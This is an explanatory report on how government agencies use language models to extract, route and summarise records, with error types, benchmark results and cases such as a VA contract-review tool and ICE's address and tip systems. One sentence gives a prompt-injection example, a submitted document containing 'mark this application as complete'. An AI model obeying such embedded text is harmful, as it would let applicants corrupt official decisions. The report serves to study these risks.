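# Language models inside government data systems: errors, checks and human review

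## Language models inside government data systems

Government agencies receive much of their information as letters, scanned forms, phone calls and case notes, but their software needs names, dates, categories and amounts. In the past few years, agencies in several countries have begun to use large language models to convert this material into data the software can use. The models extract addresses from arrest records, sort incoming mail, summarise interviews and draft decisions. Other programs or officials then use the results as ordinary data.

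*Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI* (Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Dutch government bodies, describes a large language model as software that calculates the most likely next word in a sentence, or the most likely word to fill a gap. The model splits its input into short pieces, computes a probability for every piece that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Users steer it with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. Large language models are one kind of generative AI, the class of systems that create text, images or sound on request.

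A language model produces correct and incorrect output through the same calculation. If a prompt asks for the date of birth on a smudged form, the most likely text to follow is a date, so the model may well produce a complete date that nobody could read on the paper. This is usually called hallucination. *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman in Ethos, a Singapore civil service journal, describes hallucinations as "incorrect but plausible" answers. Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust*, on transcription tools, equates the term with fabrication.

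Most people know language models as chatbots, where they read each reply and can doubt it, ask again or look elsewhere. Inside a data system, a developer writes the prompt once, and software sends it to the model with each new document. The software then stores the reply in a database field, uses it to choose a queue, or copies it into a case file. Often nobody is waiting for the reply. Doshi-Velez and Glassman describe a caseworker who checks a person's history in a summary. The summary contains nothing false but omits a chronically ill relative whom the person supports, so the caseworker misjudges how much time and money the person has.

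Chatbots are still the more common use, at least by number of applications. Hoekstra and colleagues found 81 generative AI applications in Dutch government, of which 24 were general assistants for staff and 11 handled contact with citizens. Only four transcribed speech, three checked data and two summarised. These counts don't measure how much work each application handles, and one mail-sorting system can process more documents in a day than an office of chatbot users.

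### The six steps of a data path

A data path is the series of steps that takes a record from intake to a decision or action. Each step uses the output of the one before it. The right-hand column of the table follows an invented letter from a woman who has left hospital, moved in with her sister and cannot pay her rent.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | The invented letter |
|---|---|---|---|
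| 1. Intake | Paper, a scan, a call, a recording | A digital file, usually with machine-readable text | A scan and a transcript of the handwriting |
| 2. Extraction | The text | Named fields, such as an address, a date or an amount | New address: 14 Mill Road. Moved: 3 May |
| 3. Routing | The text and the fields | A category, queue, priority or procedure | "Financial hardship", urgent queue |
| 4. Summary or draft | The case file so far | A shorter account, or a proposed memo or ruling | "Left hospital, living with sister, cannot pay rent" |
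| 5. Decision | Fields, category and summary, plus the original if someone opens it | An outcome: grant, refuse, investigate, dispatch | An official grants a hardship payment from 3 May |
| 6. Action | The outcome | A payment, a letter, an ambulance, a visit, an arrest | The payment system pays her and writes to 14 Mill Road |

Real systems skip or merge steps. Language models are used mostly for extraction, routing and drafting, and also at intake to turn speech or handwriting into text. Their use is spreading to later steps. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) expects generative AI to automate document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026). This source is testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the table,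 these tasks fall under intake, routing and part of the decision.

### Where agencies use them

The US federal inventory, to which agencies must report their uses of AI every year, is the largest of the public lists. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the total as 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 105 per cent more than in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth at nearly 70 per cent, which implies a higher count for 2024. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to report research projects.

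Those totals cover all kinds of AI. For generative AI alone, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found 32 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Of the 282, 61 per cent supported internal work such as writing and finding information, and 56 per cent were still being planned, bought or developed.

Other countries disclose their governments' use of AI in different ways. Canada's first federal register lists over 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The Dutch Algorithm Register has 1,219 entries. Australia requires government bodies to publish statements on how they use AI. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gathers these statements into a dataset. The UK publishes a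 record for each tool it considers in scope.

The systems below come from these lists, agencies' pages and press reports. Not all of them use a large language model, and the entries give the type where the agency discloses it.

- The US Department of Health and Human Services started a generative AI project to extract signs of polio outbreaks from publications, as GAO reported.
- VA has "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its high-impact uses, the federal class that requires extra safeguards, according to Government Executive.
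- Paramedics in London tested an AI tool that records their conversations with patients, and found that it saved paperwork, as the London Ambulance Service (2025) reported.
- A police force in northern England turns emergency calls into transcripts, short summaries and topic labels, according to PublicTechnology's *West Yorkshire Police deploys live AI analysis of 999 calls* (2026).
- Scotland's ambulance service ran a four-month trial in 2025 of a language model from the company Corti on copies of emergency calls, with no effect on live care, as it explains in the Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial*.
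- Seattle uses AI to help triage medical emergency calls and divert some of them, a practice that The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026) calls "under-the-radar".
- US transport officials are developing speech recognition to transcribe radio traffic between pilots and controllers across the national airspace, for later safety analysis, according to the US Department of Transportation's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*.
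- Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) labels some 25,000 letters a day by theme and flags senders who may be at risk, as it sets out in DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*.
- VA uses machine learning to fill in parts of the memos on toxic exposure that certain veterans' claims need, according to Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026).
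- WerkSaam Westfriesland, a Dutch regional employment and benefits body, transcribes its conversations with clients, as Hoekstra and colleagues found.
- English councils can use a tool named Extract to turn scanned planning orders into map data and text fields, according to MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026), from the housing ministry's digital team. It uses language models for the text, as the team explained in MHCLG Digital's *Extract using AI to unlock historic planning data* (2025).
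- UK government analysts tried language models on regulations, to produce the descriptive tags that a public database needs, in the Government Analysis Function's *Regulatory Language Processor*.
- One Dutch public body uses Google's Gemini to correlate security alerts and, where possible, to respond to them automatically, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register.
- Canada's immigration department has used AI models, of a type it does not specify, to speed up over 7 million routine applications, according to the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*.
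- US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) extracts addresses from criminal records with language models, as its parent department states in DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*; it also sorts tips with them and scores job applicants with GPT-4, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

To these belong the UK's tool for summarising asylum interviews and Nevada's for drafting rulings on unemployment appeals.

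In such lists, "LLM" can refer to a model far smaller than those behind current chatbots. DWP writes that it trained its mail tools "using LLM", but the model it names is BART, a language model from 2019 with about 406 million parameters. BART compares a letter with a sentence for each theme and scores whether the letter implies that sentence. It generates no text here, so it can mislabel a letter but not invent an address. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the department considered large language models for a similar job, flagging urgent messages in online benefit accounts, but does not use them.

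The lists also have gaps that affect the systems covered here. During Extract's early testing, its developers wrote in Digital Land's *A note on the technology* that the tool was exempt from the UK's transparency record because it did not "assist, supplement or automate" a decision with public effect. A tool that only prepares data can therefore stay off the register, even if many decisions later draw on that data. The Dutch register is not yet compulsory. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, found that over 80 per cent of the risk-management fields in the Homeland Security inventory appeared to be empty. A survey like this one can show that such systems exist in many fields, but not how many there are.

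### Why agencies adopt them

Agencies most often cite the volume of work as their reason for using language models. West Yorkshire's police take almost 450,000 emergency calls and 700,000 other calls a year. VA pays disability compensation to over 6.9 million veterans and relatives. Its workload comes in surges, and an agency cannot easily hire and train staff for a surge that may pass. When VA decided in 2010 to presume that certain diseases resulted from the herbicide Agent Orange, it had to decide 260,000 new and previously refused claims, as Thomas recounts. A 2022 law on toxic exposures brought another surge. The law also requires exposure memos that take a person 30 to 60 minutes each, according to Nextgov.

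Ordinary software has for decades processed millions of standard forms, where the date of birth is always in the same box, so volume alone does not call for a language model. DWP's scanner receives the mail for which the department has no automatic handling rules. English planning records are in scanned PDFs and old maps, some with handwritten notes, and each council has organised them differently. ICE says it uses its address tool because the addresses are in hard-to-read, unstructured records. A language model does not need a separate program for each layout and often needs little or no extra training for each task, so agencies can apply it to new kinds of documents with little extra work.

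MHCLG Digital states that an officer can take up to two hours to process a planning record, and that Extract can process some types in two minutes. Officers still review every output before exporting it, and around two thirds of cases needed only minor edits. The time spent on review and on larger edits in the other cases reduces the time saved.

### Why errors behave differently in a data path

A chatbot's mistake goes to the person who asked the question, but when a language model runs inside a government data system, often nobody reads its output when an error occurs. The output is then used in later steps as if it were correct, and the same fault can repeat across thousands of cases.

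In DWP's mail system, an error by the vulnerability scanner can go unnoticed. The department says its tools run with "no interaction by the public or DWP staff". Each letter goes first to the scanner. If the scanner flags it, the letter's reference number enters a daily report, which analysts assess before passing it on. If not, the letter moves on to a second tool, which gives it a label such as "change of address". A letter from someone in danger that the scanner misses is therefore labelled like routine post and left out of the only list that analysts check for people in danger. The department has kept its ordinary casework in place, so a member of staff may still notice the danger when handling the letter, but the scanner's output gives them no reason to handle it sooner.

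Once a value is in a database, the people who use it don't usually see where it came from. Extract's data goes into councils' own systems and a national planning platform, and the ministry expects other software to use such data to give applicants automated guidance. If a conservation area's boundary is wrong and the reviewing officer misses it, the guidance will be wrong too, and the applicant will have no reason to ask for the scanned original. In the invented case above, if the model recorded 14 Mill Road as 41, the decision letter would go to a stranger even though the payment system worked correctly.

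A single model with a single prompt tends to treat similar documents alike, so it is likely to repeat its mistakes, whereas different clerks tend to make different ones. Automation without a language model also repeats mistakes. Thomas reports that VA's inspector general reviewed automated decisions on benefits for service-connected deaths and found legal or procedural problems in almost all the decisions and notification letters. Once someone finds a repeated fault, it is easier to repair, because one correction fixes every later case.

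### Error rates, false alarms and misses

The simplest measure of a system's mistakes is its error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. For a system that flags cases, it helps to separate false positives (cases it flagged but should not have) from false negatives (cases it should have flagged but did not).

VA, which checks changes to veterans' bank details for fraud, has reported that one or two in every 1,000 are fraudulent. At the higher rate, 10,000 changes would include 20 frauds. Suppose a model flags 15 of them, along with 100 honest changes (these results are invented). It has made 100 false positives and 5 false negatives, so its error rate is 105 in 10,000, or about 1 per cent, even though it missed a quarter of the frauds. A program that never flagged anything would miss all the frauds but have a lower error rate, 0.2 per cent.

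The two kinds of mistake also differ in who notices them. The 100 honest changes go to investigators, who can clear them. The five missed frauds go through as normal updates, and the money goes to a thief until a veteran complains. These missed frauds are silent errors, which are wrong outputs in the right form, so no program stops and no one is alerted. Recording house number 14 as 41 is also a silent error, because 41 is a valid house number.

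Measuring any of these rates requires enough cases with known correct answers. DWP tested its mail tools before launch on at least 15 synthetic letters per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, and reports no failures on the test set. A model that fails on 18 per cent of letters would still handle 15 out of 15 correctly about one time in twenty, even if the synthetic letters perfectly resembled real post. After launch, staff reviewed outputs by hand each day and adjusted the thresholds. At 25,000 letters a day, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 250 wrongly handled letters.

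## Errors in extracting and converting records

To extract data from a letter, a developer gives the model the text or a scanned image, together with a schema, which is a formal description of the fields the output must have and the types of value each can hold. A schema for the invented hospital letter might list a new address (text), a moving date (a date) and a monthly rent (a number). The model returns the completed fields, usually in JSON, a text format that most software can read. If the letter doesn't include the rent, the model should return null for that field, meaning it has no value.

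A program can check this output against the schema and reject a rent of "about six hundred", but it will accept any number, including last year's rent or the rent of the sister's house.

### Types of extraction error

The examples in this table are invented and mostly follow the same letter.

| Error | Example | Why it passes as valid data |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | The moving date, 3 May, becomes 8 May | 8 May is a possible date |
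| Omission | The letter mentions two children, but the record has one | A list with one child is a valid list |
| Wrong choice among candidates | The letter gives an old and a new address, and the record has the old one | Both are real addresses |
| Invented value | The letter gives no phone number, but the record has one | It has the right number of digits |
| Wrong unit or date format | A weekly rent of 150 goes into the monthly field | 150 is a valid amount |
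| Outdated source version | The model correctly copies the rent from a tenancy agreement that a newer one has replaced | The value matches the document |
| Truncated input | The system sends the model three pages, but the medical evidence is on page nine | Every field holds a value or a permitted null |

In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on images of documents and collected examples of their errors. In one case, a model read a tax of 2.32 as 4.32. In others, a model extracted a line next to the address instead of the address itself, entered a net total as the gross amount, or gave an address that was nowhere in the image.

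*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) counts an omission when the output lacks a value that is in the document, and a hallucination when the model fills a field that should be empty. Omissions are often harder to notice, because many records correctly contain empty fields. A null under "dependants" can mean that a claimant has none, or that the model missed them.

Models seem more likely to invent values when a form has many blank fields. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026; separate from the other benchmark of that name) describes invented values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense documents. Such documents also repeat dates, reference numbers and amounts in the same format, so a model can put a genuine value in the wrong field. With tables, a model can read every number correctly and still assign some to the wrong column, for example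 when one heading spans several columns.

Conversion also introduces errors. For example, 3/5/2026 means 3 May in Britain but 5 March in the United States. If a system swaps day and month, 132 of the 365 dates in a year become a different valid date, 12 stay the same, and 221 get a month above 12, which ordinary software rejects. An agency could therefore repair the rejected records without realising that the same fault had changed many others.

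Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, give an example of a record with two errors. The source text describes an invoice of 12 February 2024 for $1,530.00, but the output has 31 February as the date and 1530.50 as the amount. A date check would catch the first error because 31 February doesn't exist, but a check for valid amounts would miss the second because 1530.50 is a plausible amount.

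A reviewer can find the first five errors in the table by comparing the record with the page. This doesn't work for an outdated source, because the page and the record agree, so the reviewer would need a newer document. To find errors from truncated input, the reviewer has to open the whole document, not just the part that the model received.

Some errors start before the language model runs. Many systems first use optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn an image of text into characters for the language model to process. OCR developers usually report the share of characters or words that the software gets wrong. According to *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark of extraction from noisy documents, such averages can hide errors in the values that matter. If the software misreads one character on a 2,000-character page, the character error rate is only 0.05 per cent, but that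 character may be a digit in a bank account number. The benchmark also found that a stronger language model cannot recover information lost in an earlier step.

A submitted document may contain text that the model treats as an instruction, such as "mark this application as complete."

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. VA had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, was assigned to sort them. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He started on 17 March and used AI to help write the code for an AI tool, finishing the first version on his second day.

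The details are public because ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the contracts the code had flagged, and later interviewed Lavingia. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how the reporters compared the results with public contracting websites and talked to people who knew what the contracts were for.

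The tool ran in two passes, and in both the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The opening pages of these contracts contain little more than a summary, so the model usually had no detailed description of the work. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia said the tool had to use an older model that the department had already contracted for.

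In the first pass, the model extracted the contract number, the total value and other key details. This was unnecessary, because public databases such as USASpending, the federal government's spending website, already held accurate values, and it introduced errors. Sometimes the model read an outdated version of the contract and reported a misleadingly large amount. In other cases it picked an irrelevant number from the page. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

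Together those 1,100 entries would total about $37 billion. Outdated versions and badly chosen numbers could each explain some wrong values, but would not easily produce the same figure 1,100 times, so the entries probably had a common cause. Each entry was a properly formed dollar amount, so only a comparison with other records or a spending database would have exposed the error.

In the second pass, the model classified each contract by whether it was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. The prompt excluded work that directly supported patient care, but didn't define core medical work or benefits. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including some for VA offices' internet connections. Almost every justification referred to direct patient care, and in a third of cases the model wrote that VA's own staff could do the work.

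The wrong dollar values may therefore have affected these verdicts less than the missing pages and vague instructions did. ProPublica does not trace any cancellation to an inflated value. But the two faults came from the same shortcut, since the tool relied on the first few pages for both facts and judgements.

In one case, the model found nothing to use in those pages and labelled every field of the contract "not found", but it still flagged the contract in the second pass. Its justification began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", and it then assumed that the contract was for administrative or similar support. The contract actually covered preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, including three in Maryland. Staff use these lifts to reposition patients, and the contract described them as "critical safety devices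 for employees and patients".

The "not found" result was arguably acceptable, because it is better than an invented answer. The failure came afterwards, when the tool let a record without any data go on to a verdict and the model treated the lack of evidence that the work was important as a reason to cut it. A rule that sent empty records to a person would have caught this error.

Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors in the extracted values and that nobody terminated a contract without human review. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that decisions to cancel or reduce contracts followed multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff.

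VA says it cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This overlap doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations, since officials could have chosen the same contracts for other reasons. It is also unclear how much the human review could correct. Employees told ProPublica that during DOGE's earlier contract cuts, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email from that period limited the justification to 255 characters. Many people inside VA said they could not tell who made the final decisions.

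### ELITE and the extraction of addresses

The contract tool extracted values that a database already held. ICE's Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE) tool deals with addresses, which change over time and often have no single reliable source. Palantir supplies the tool, and ICE put it into operation on 7 June 2025.

According to DHS, the criminal records include warrants and rap sheets (lists of a person's arrests and convictions), and the language models do only the extraction. The system puts the addresses into a standard format and adds them to leads, which are records about people ICE may want to find. Officers review the leads, decide which are actionable and share those with other offices.

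Officers see more than the extracted addresses. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* describes a map of potential deportation targets, a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's address. The score uses data from the US health department and other agencies. An address on the map may therefore come from a database without going through a language model.

In February 2026 a federal judge in Oregon, ruling on arrests without warrants, cited testimony that leads from an ICE surveillance app were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The Daily Beast reported that an officer testified that the app could show 100 per cent for an address where the person does not live, and added, "You still do your checks". The testimony is about leads in general. A bad lead could come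 from a model's misreading, an old database entry or a recent move, and the officers had no need to find out which. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public information on the tool's accuracy, its precise data sources or its safeguards for human review.

Suppose a model has to extract a man's home address from a 2016 rap sheet. The sheet lists the home address he gave when police arrested him, and the addresses of the shop he stole from and the police station. The model might choose the shop, where the owner lives upstairs. Or it might correctly choose the home, which the man left in 2019. Either way, ELITE receives a complete, real address and converts it to the same format as every other address. If the address arrives without the rap sheet's date, an officer has no sign that the information is ten years old.

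An officer who looks for a more recent record would probably discard the lead. Without that check, the officer might take a team to a home where the man does not live, and the people there could face questioning, forced entry or detention despite having no connection to him. Many people can act on a lead. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that ELITE comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone.

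A language model that extracts the wrong address could lead officers to raid the wrong home, but this harm has not been documented. Neither the Oregon testimony nor the reporting on ELITE connects such a raid to an address that a model extracted. DHS says that officers validate the output and its source before they act, and gives this as one reason for not classing the tool as high-impact.

A raid in Minnesota shows the harm that can follow when officers do not find the people they want at an address, though no report links it to ELITE or to any extraction error. On 18 January 2026 ICE officers broke open the door of ChongLy Thao, a US citizen in St Paul, at gunpoint. They led him out into freezing weather in underwear and a blanket and brought him home a couple of hours later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Minnesota authorities investigate arrest by ICE of a Hmong American man*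 (2026). Homeland Security said the officers were looking for two convicted sex offenders. One of them was already in prison, according to the state's corrections department (Wight, 2026, *ICE target was already in prison when agents detained St. Paul man*). ICE says the men had ties to the property, which Thao and his family deny.

### Measured accuracy

Neither VA nor ICE has given an error rate for these tools. Researchers have measured the accuracy of extraction on other documents, and it ranged from nearly perfect to too low to be useful, depending on the document, the number of fields and the system.

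| Test | Material | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 6,133 short documents, including forms, receipts and administrative papers | 15 models | Best average score: 82% on preset fields |
| Ferguson and colleagues | 35 PDFs with 2,076 pages | 6 models | 51% of outputs had a valid format; 73% of the fields in those were correct |
| Zhang and colleagues | 370 documents with 4,869 pages, including scans and handwriting | 14 systems | One model scored 88% on documents of up to 10 pages and 28% on those over 50 |

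The first and third tests report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) with recall (the share of expected values that the system found). A high score requires both, so a model cannot do well by filling in only the easy fields or by guessing at everything.

#### Short documents and forms

The best model in the test by Ji and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 84 per cent on administrative documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 63 per cent on the same set. The gap is so large that an agency cannot take one model's score as a guide to another's, even if both models are well known.

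In a second part of the test, each document had its own list of fields. Forms were the hardest type in this part, especially for smaller models, because their boxes and labels are scattered and it is often unclear where one field ends. A model wrote the content and layout of these artificial documents, and the researchers added visual noise to imitate real scans.

A value counted as correct only if every character matched after some standard clean-up, so a minor misspelling of a street name could lower the score as much as a wrong house number. The scores therefore probably exaggerate the share of errors that would harm anyone. The researchers also checked whether extracted values appeared anywhere in the document. Models that did about equally well on this check still had very different F1 scores, because a value can appear in the document but belong to a different field.

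Most tests compare models with an answer key rather than with the clerks whose work they might take over. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compares a model with a human extractor on ultrasound reports about endometriosis. The best locally run model, gpt-oss-20b, got 97.3 per cent of dates and 92.7 per cent of numbers right. It did worse on free text and categories, where it often left things out or used inconsistent terms. The human extractor rarely misunderstood a report but made data-entry mistakes, such as failing to split a three-part measurement across three fields. A check designed to catch typical human mistakes could miss many of the model's omissions.

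#### Long documents and many fields

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that the amount a model has to write matters more than the amount it has to read. Their tests included credit agreements that averaged 137 pages but had only 13 fields to fill. The four models that could accept files of this length got between 81 and 87 per cent of the fields right. Company financial reports were shorter but required 369 fields, and none of the six models produced any valid output for them.

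Of the 210 attempts in the test, 103 failed outright because the model returned nothing, broke the format, stopped halfway or could not accept the file. Software can detect these failures and send the document to a person. The other 107 outputs were valid, but 27 per cent of their fields were wrong, and checking the format would not have revealed the errors. Part of that figure comes from how the test scores lists. For sports results, 27 of 30 outputs were valid but only 12.5 per cent of fields passed, since a structural fault in a nested list could fail the whole list even when most of its values were right.

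The researchers then repeated the test with the providers' structured output modes, which restrict the model to text that fits the schema. The share of valid outputs fell from 51 to 37 per cent, largely because the providers' systems rejected the more complicated schemas. GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements also fell, from 87 to 70 per cent. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which tests open models on extraction from messages, found that changing the prompting method shifts errors between broken formats and wrong values. An agency that changes its prompt to prevent format failures may therefore see fewer errors flagged while more wrong values enter its data.

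In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, lists were the main problem in long documents. A model can read each row correctly but stop early, turning a schedule of 300 payments into a valid list of 80. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 per cent on short documents but 27.9 per cent on long ones. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, a specialised product, scored 94.4 per cent on the long ones. The researchers work for the company that makes it, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. But OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5, scored 93.6 per cent across all the documents. It cost 27.8 cents a page, compared with 8.1 cents for LlamaExtract. Some systems can therefore handle long documents, but the cost adds up when an agency processes millions of pages.

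#### From test scores to government records

The answer keys used to test extraction can also contain mistakes. Goh and Mueller, whose company sells software for finding errors in data, found major errors in the answer keys of every public structured extraction test they examined. For part of their material, Zhang and colleagues accepted a value as correct when several AI systems agreed on it. They chose systems from different families because related ones share mistakes, but a mistake made by all of them would still be counted as correct.

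Some scores also undercount one type of error. The main measures in *From Pixels to Pairs* show how many of the expected values a model recovered. They do not fully penalise values that the model added, so a system could invent fields and still score well.

The models in these tests date from mid-2026 or earlier. Newer ones probably do better, but agencies do not always use the newest models, as the VA tool shows. Agencies' documents may also be harder to read than the test material, with old photocopies, stamps across the text and notes in the margin.

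Even high accuracy on each field can leave many faulty records. Suppose a form has 20 fields and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of records will contain at least one. At 97 per cent accuracy per field, that share rises to about 46 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster in the worst scans, so fewer records would be faulty, but those records would have several errors each.

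## Errors in classifying and routing cases

In the next step, routing, the developer usually gives the model the text and a list of categories, and software acts on the category the model returns. In some systems the model also picks a function, a small program that does one job, such as opening a claim or sending a form.

### Categories that don't exist and categories that don't fit

The invented letter from the woman who cannot pay her rent might reach an agency with queues for "Financial hardship", "Change of address" and a dozen other matters. In hallucinated routing, the model returns the name of a queue or function that doesn't exist, such as a "Housing emergency" queue. The model might also return "Change of address", which is a real queue but the wrong one for a letter about unpaid rent.

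Software can easily reject "Housing emergency" by checking whether the name is in a list. If it isn't, the program reports a fault and the letter waits for someone to sort it. "Change of address" is in the list, so the letter goes to that queue, where a clerk or another program updates the address and nobody considers the rent.

A careless fix for unknown labels can turn a visible error into a hidden one. If the developer sends every letter with an unknown label to a general queue, the letter marked "Housing emergency" will join the routine post and no one will notice the mistake.

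At one Greek hospital, language models chose wrong categories far more often than invalid ones. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 emergency patients and had them choose one of 15 destinations for each patient. Depending on the model, 2.1 to 9.6 per cent of outputs were invalid, for example because they named a nonexistent clinic or broke the required format, and the researchers excluded these. Among the valid outputs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same destination as the doctors for 67.1 per cent of patients. A validity check on that model would have stopped about 1,500 outputs and let through about 12,500 that disagreed with the doctors.

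The share of invalid outputs was also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek produced the most invalid outputs but agreed with the doctors' choice of clinic far more often than GPT-5 in Thinking mode, which produced the fewest.

Claude Sonnet 4 routed patients well when their complaint involved a specific part of the body, with an F1 score of 0.87 for ophthalmology. Its score was 0.19 for the shock room, which takes critically ill patients, and it chose internal medicine for many patients who should have been routed by severity. Severity depends on vital signs and context, and some records lacked vital signs. The list of destinations also included orthopaedics, although the hospital has no orthopaedics department and treats few such cases.

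### The ICE recruitment error

In autumn 2025, ICE was trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of the year. Recruits who were already law enforcement officers took a four-week online course. Everyone else had to attend an eight-week course at the academy in Georgia, which covers immigration law and gun handling and includes fitness tests.

ICE used an AI tool to find applicants who qualified for its short course for experienced recruits, according to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026). Two law enforcement officials told the broadcaster that the tool flagged anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The tool classed most new applicants as experienced, though many had never worked for a police force.

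Both courses were real, so the software had no invalid label to reject. ICE found the mistake in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring surge, and staff began reviewing new hires' résumés by hand.

The Department of Homeland Security said that the error, which it called a "technological snag", affected about 200 of 12,000 hires, who then reported to the academy for full training, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*. The department also said that no candidate went on enforcement duty without "appropriate training and credentials".

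The officials said that many recruits had reached field offices without proper training. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reported that the officials did not know how many, or how many of those recruits had gone out to make immigration arrests. The officials added that field offices give officers further training before they go onto the street, and that the affected recruits had most likely received it.

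The department's figure of less than 2 per cent understates the tool's error rate. The tool could wrongly shorten training only for people without police experience, and the department expected experienced officers to make up over 85 per cent of new hires. That leaves fewer than 1,800 people without experience among the 12,000, so the error affected at least one in nine of them.

The wrong label may have affected background checks as well as training. Recruits with police experience faced less scrutiny in these checks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE skipped basic checks in rush for recruits, whistleblower says* (2026). It is not known whether any of the misclassified recruits got the lighter checks.

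No one has confirmed that the tool was a language model, either. NBC News calls it an "AI tool". Wilkins, in *ICE’s AI Tool Has Been a Complete Disaster*, calls it an "untested large language model" but cites NBC's report, which does not say that. The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory lists a résumé tool that scored candidates with GPT-4, but FedScoop could not tell whether it was the same tool. ICE first deployed the résumé tool in January 2026, months after the error, and had retired it by July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

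The behaviour the officials described looks more like that of a keyword search than a language model. Current language models can usually tell a compliance officer from a police officer, though a badly written prompt could produce the same result.

### ICE tip sorting and the fixed list

ICE uses a language model to sort tips from the public. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a Palantir system in operation since 2 May 2025. For each tip that arrives through the web form, the model writes a short summary in English, whatever the original language, and recommends a case category from a predefined list. The system is meant to help staff find and act on urgent tips sooner. Analysts read the summary before they review the details. DHS does not class the system as high-impact.

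ICE expects 515,358 tips a year, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). Analysts search government databases for the people or businesses in a tip, write a report and refer leads to the office responsible for that area and type of case. ICE's *Suspicious/Criminal Activity Tip Reporting* puts the staff time at 30 minutes per tip, or about 258,000 hours a year. That would occupy more than 120 full-time employees, so the order in which analysts read the tips matters.

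Developers can restrict a model's answers to a fixed list, which prevents it from inventing a destination for a case. The list also stops the model from labeling one tip "people smuggling" and the next "human smuggling", which could scatter similar cases across several queues.

A model that must choose from a fixed list of categories can still choose the wrong one. Suppose a neighbour reports that a family keeps its cleaner's passport and never lets her out alone. The model might classify the tip as visa fraud, although it describes forced labour. If a tip fits none of the categories, the model still has to choose one, unless the list includes an option such as "unclear".

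The list doesn't restrict the summary either. A model that misreads a tip will probably repeat the mistake in both the summary and the category, so the two will seem to confirm each other. If the tip is in another language, the analyst has to click a button to translate the full description, and an analyst in a hurry may rely on the summary alone.

Analysts still review the tips, so a wrong category may only cause a delay, but a delay of several weeks could be serious for the cleaner in the example.

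### Rare cases and false alarms

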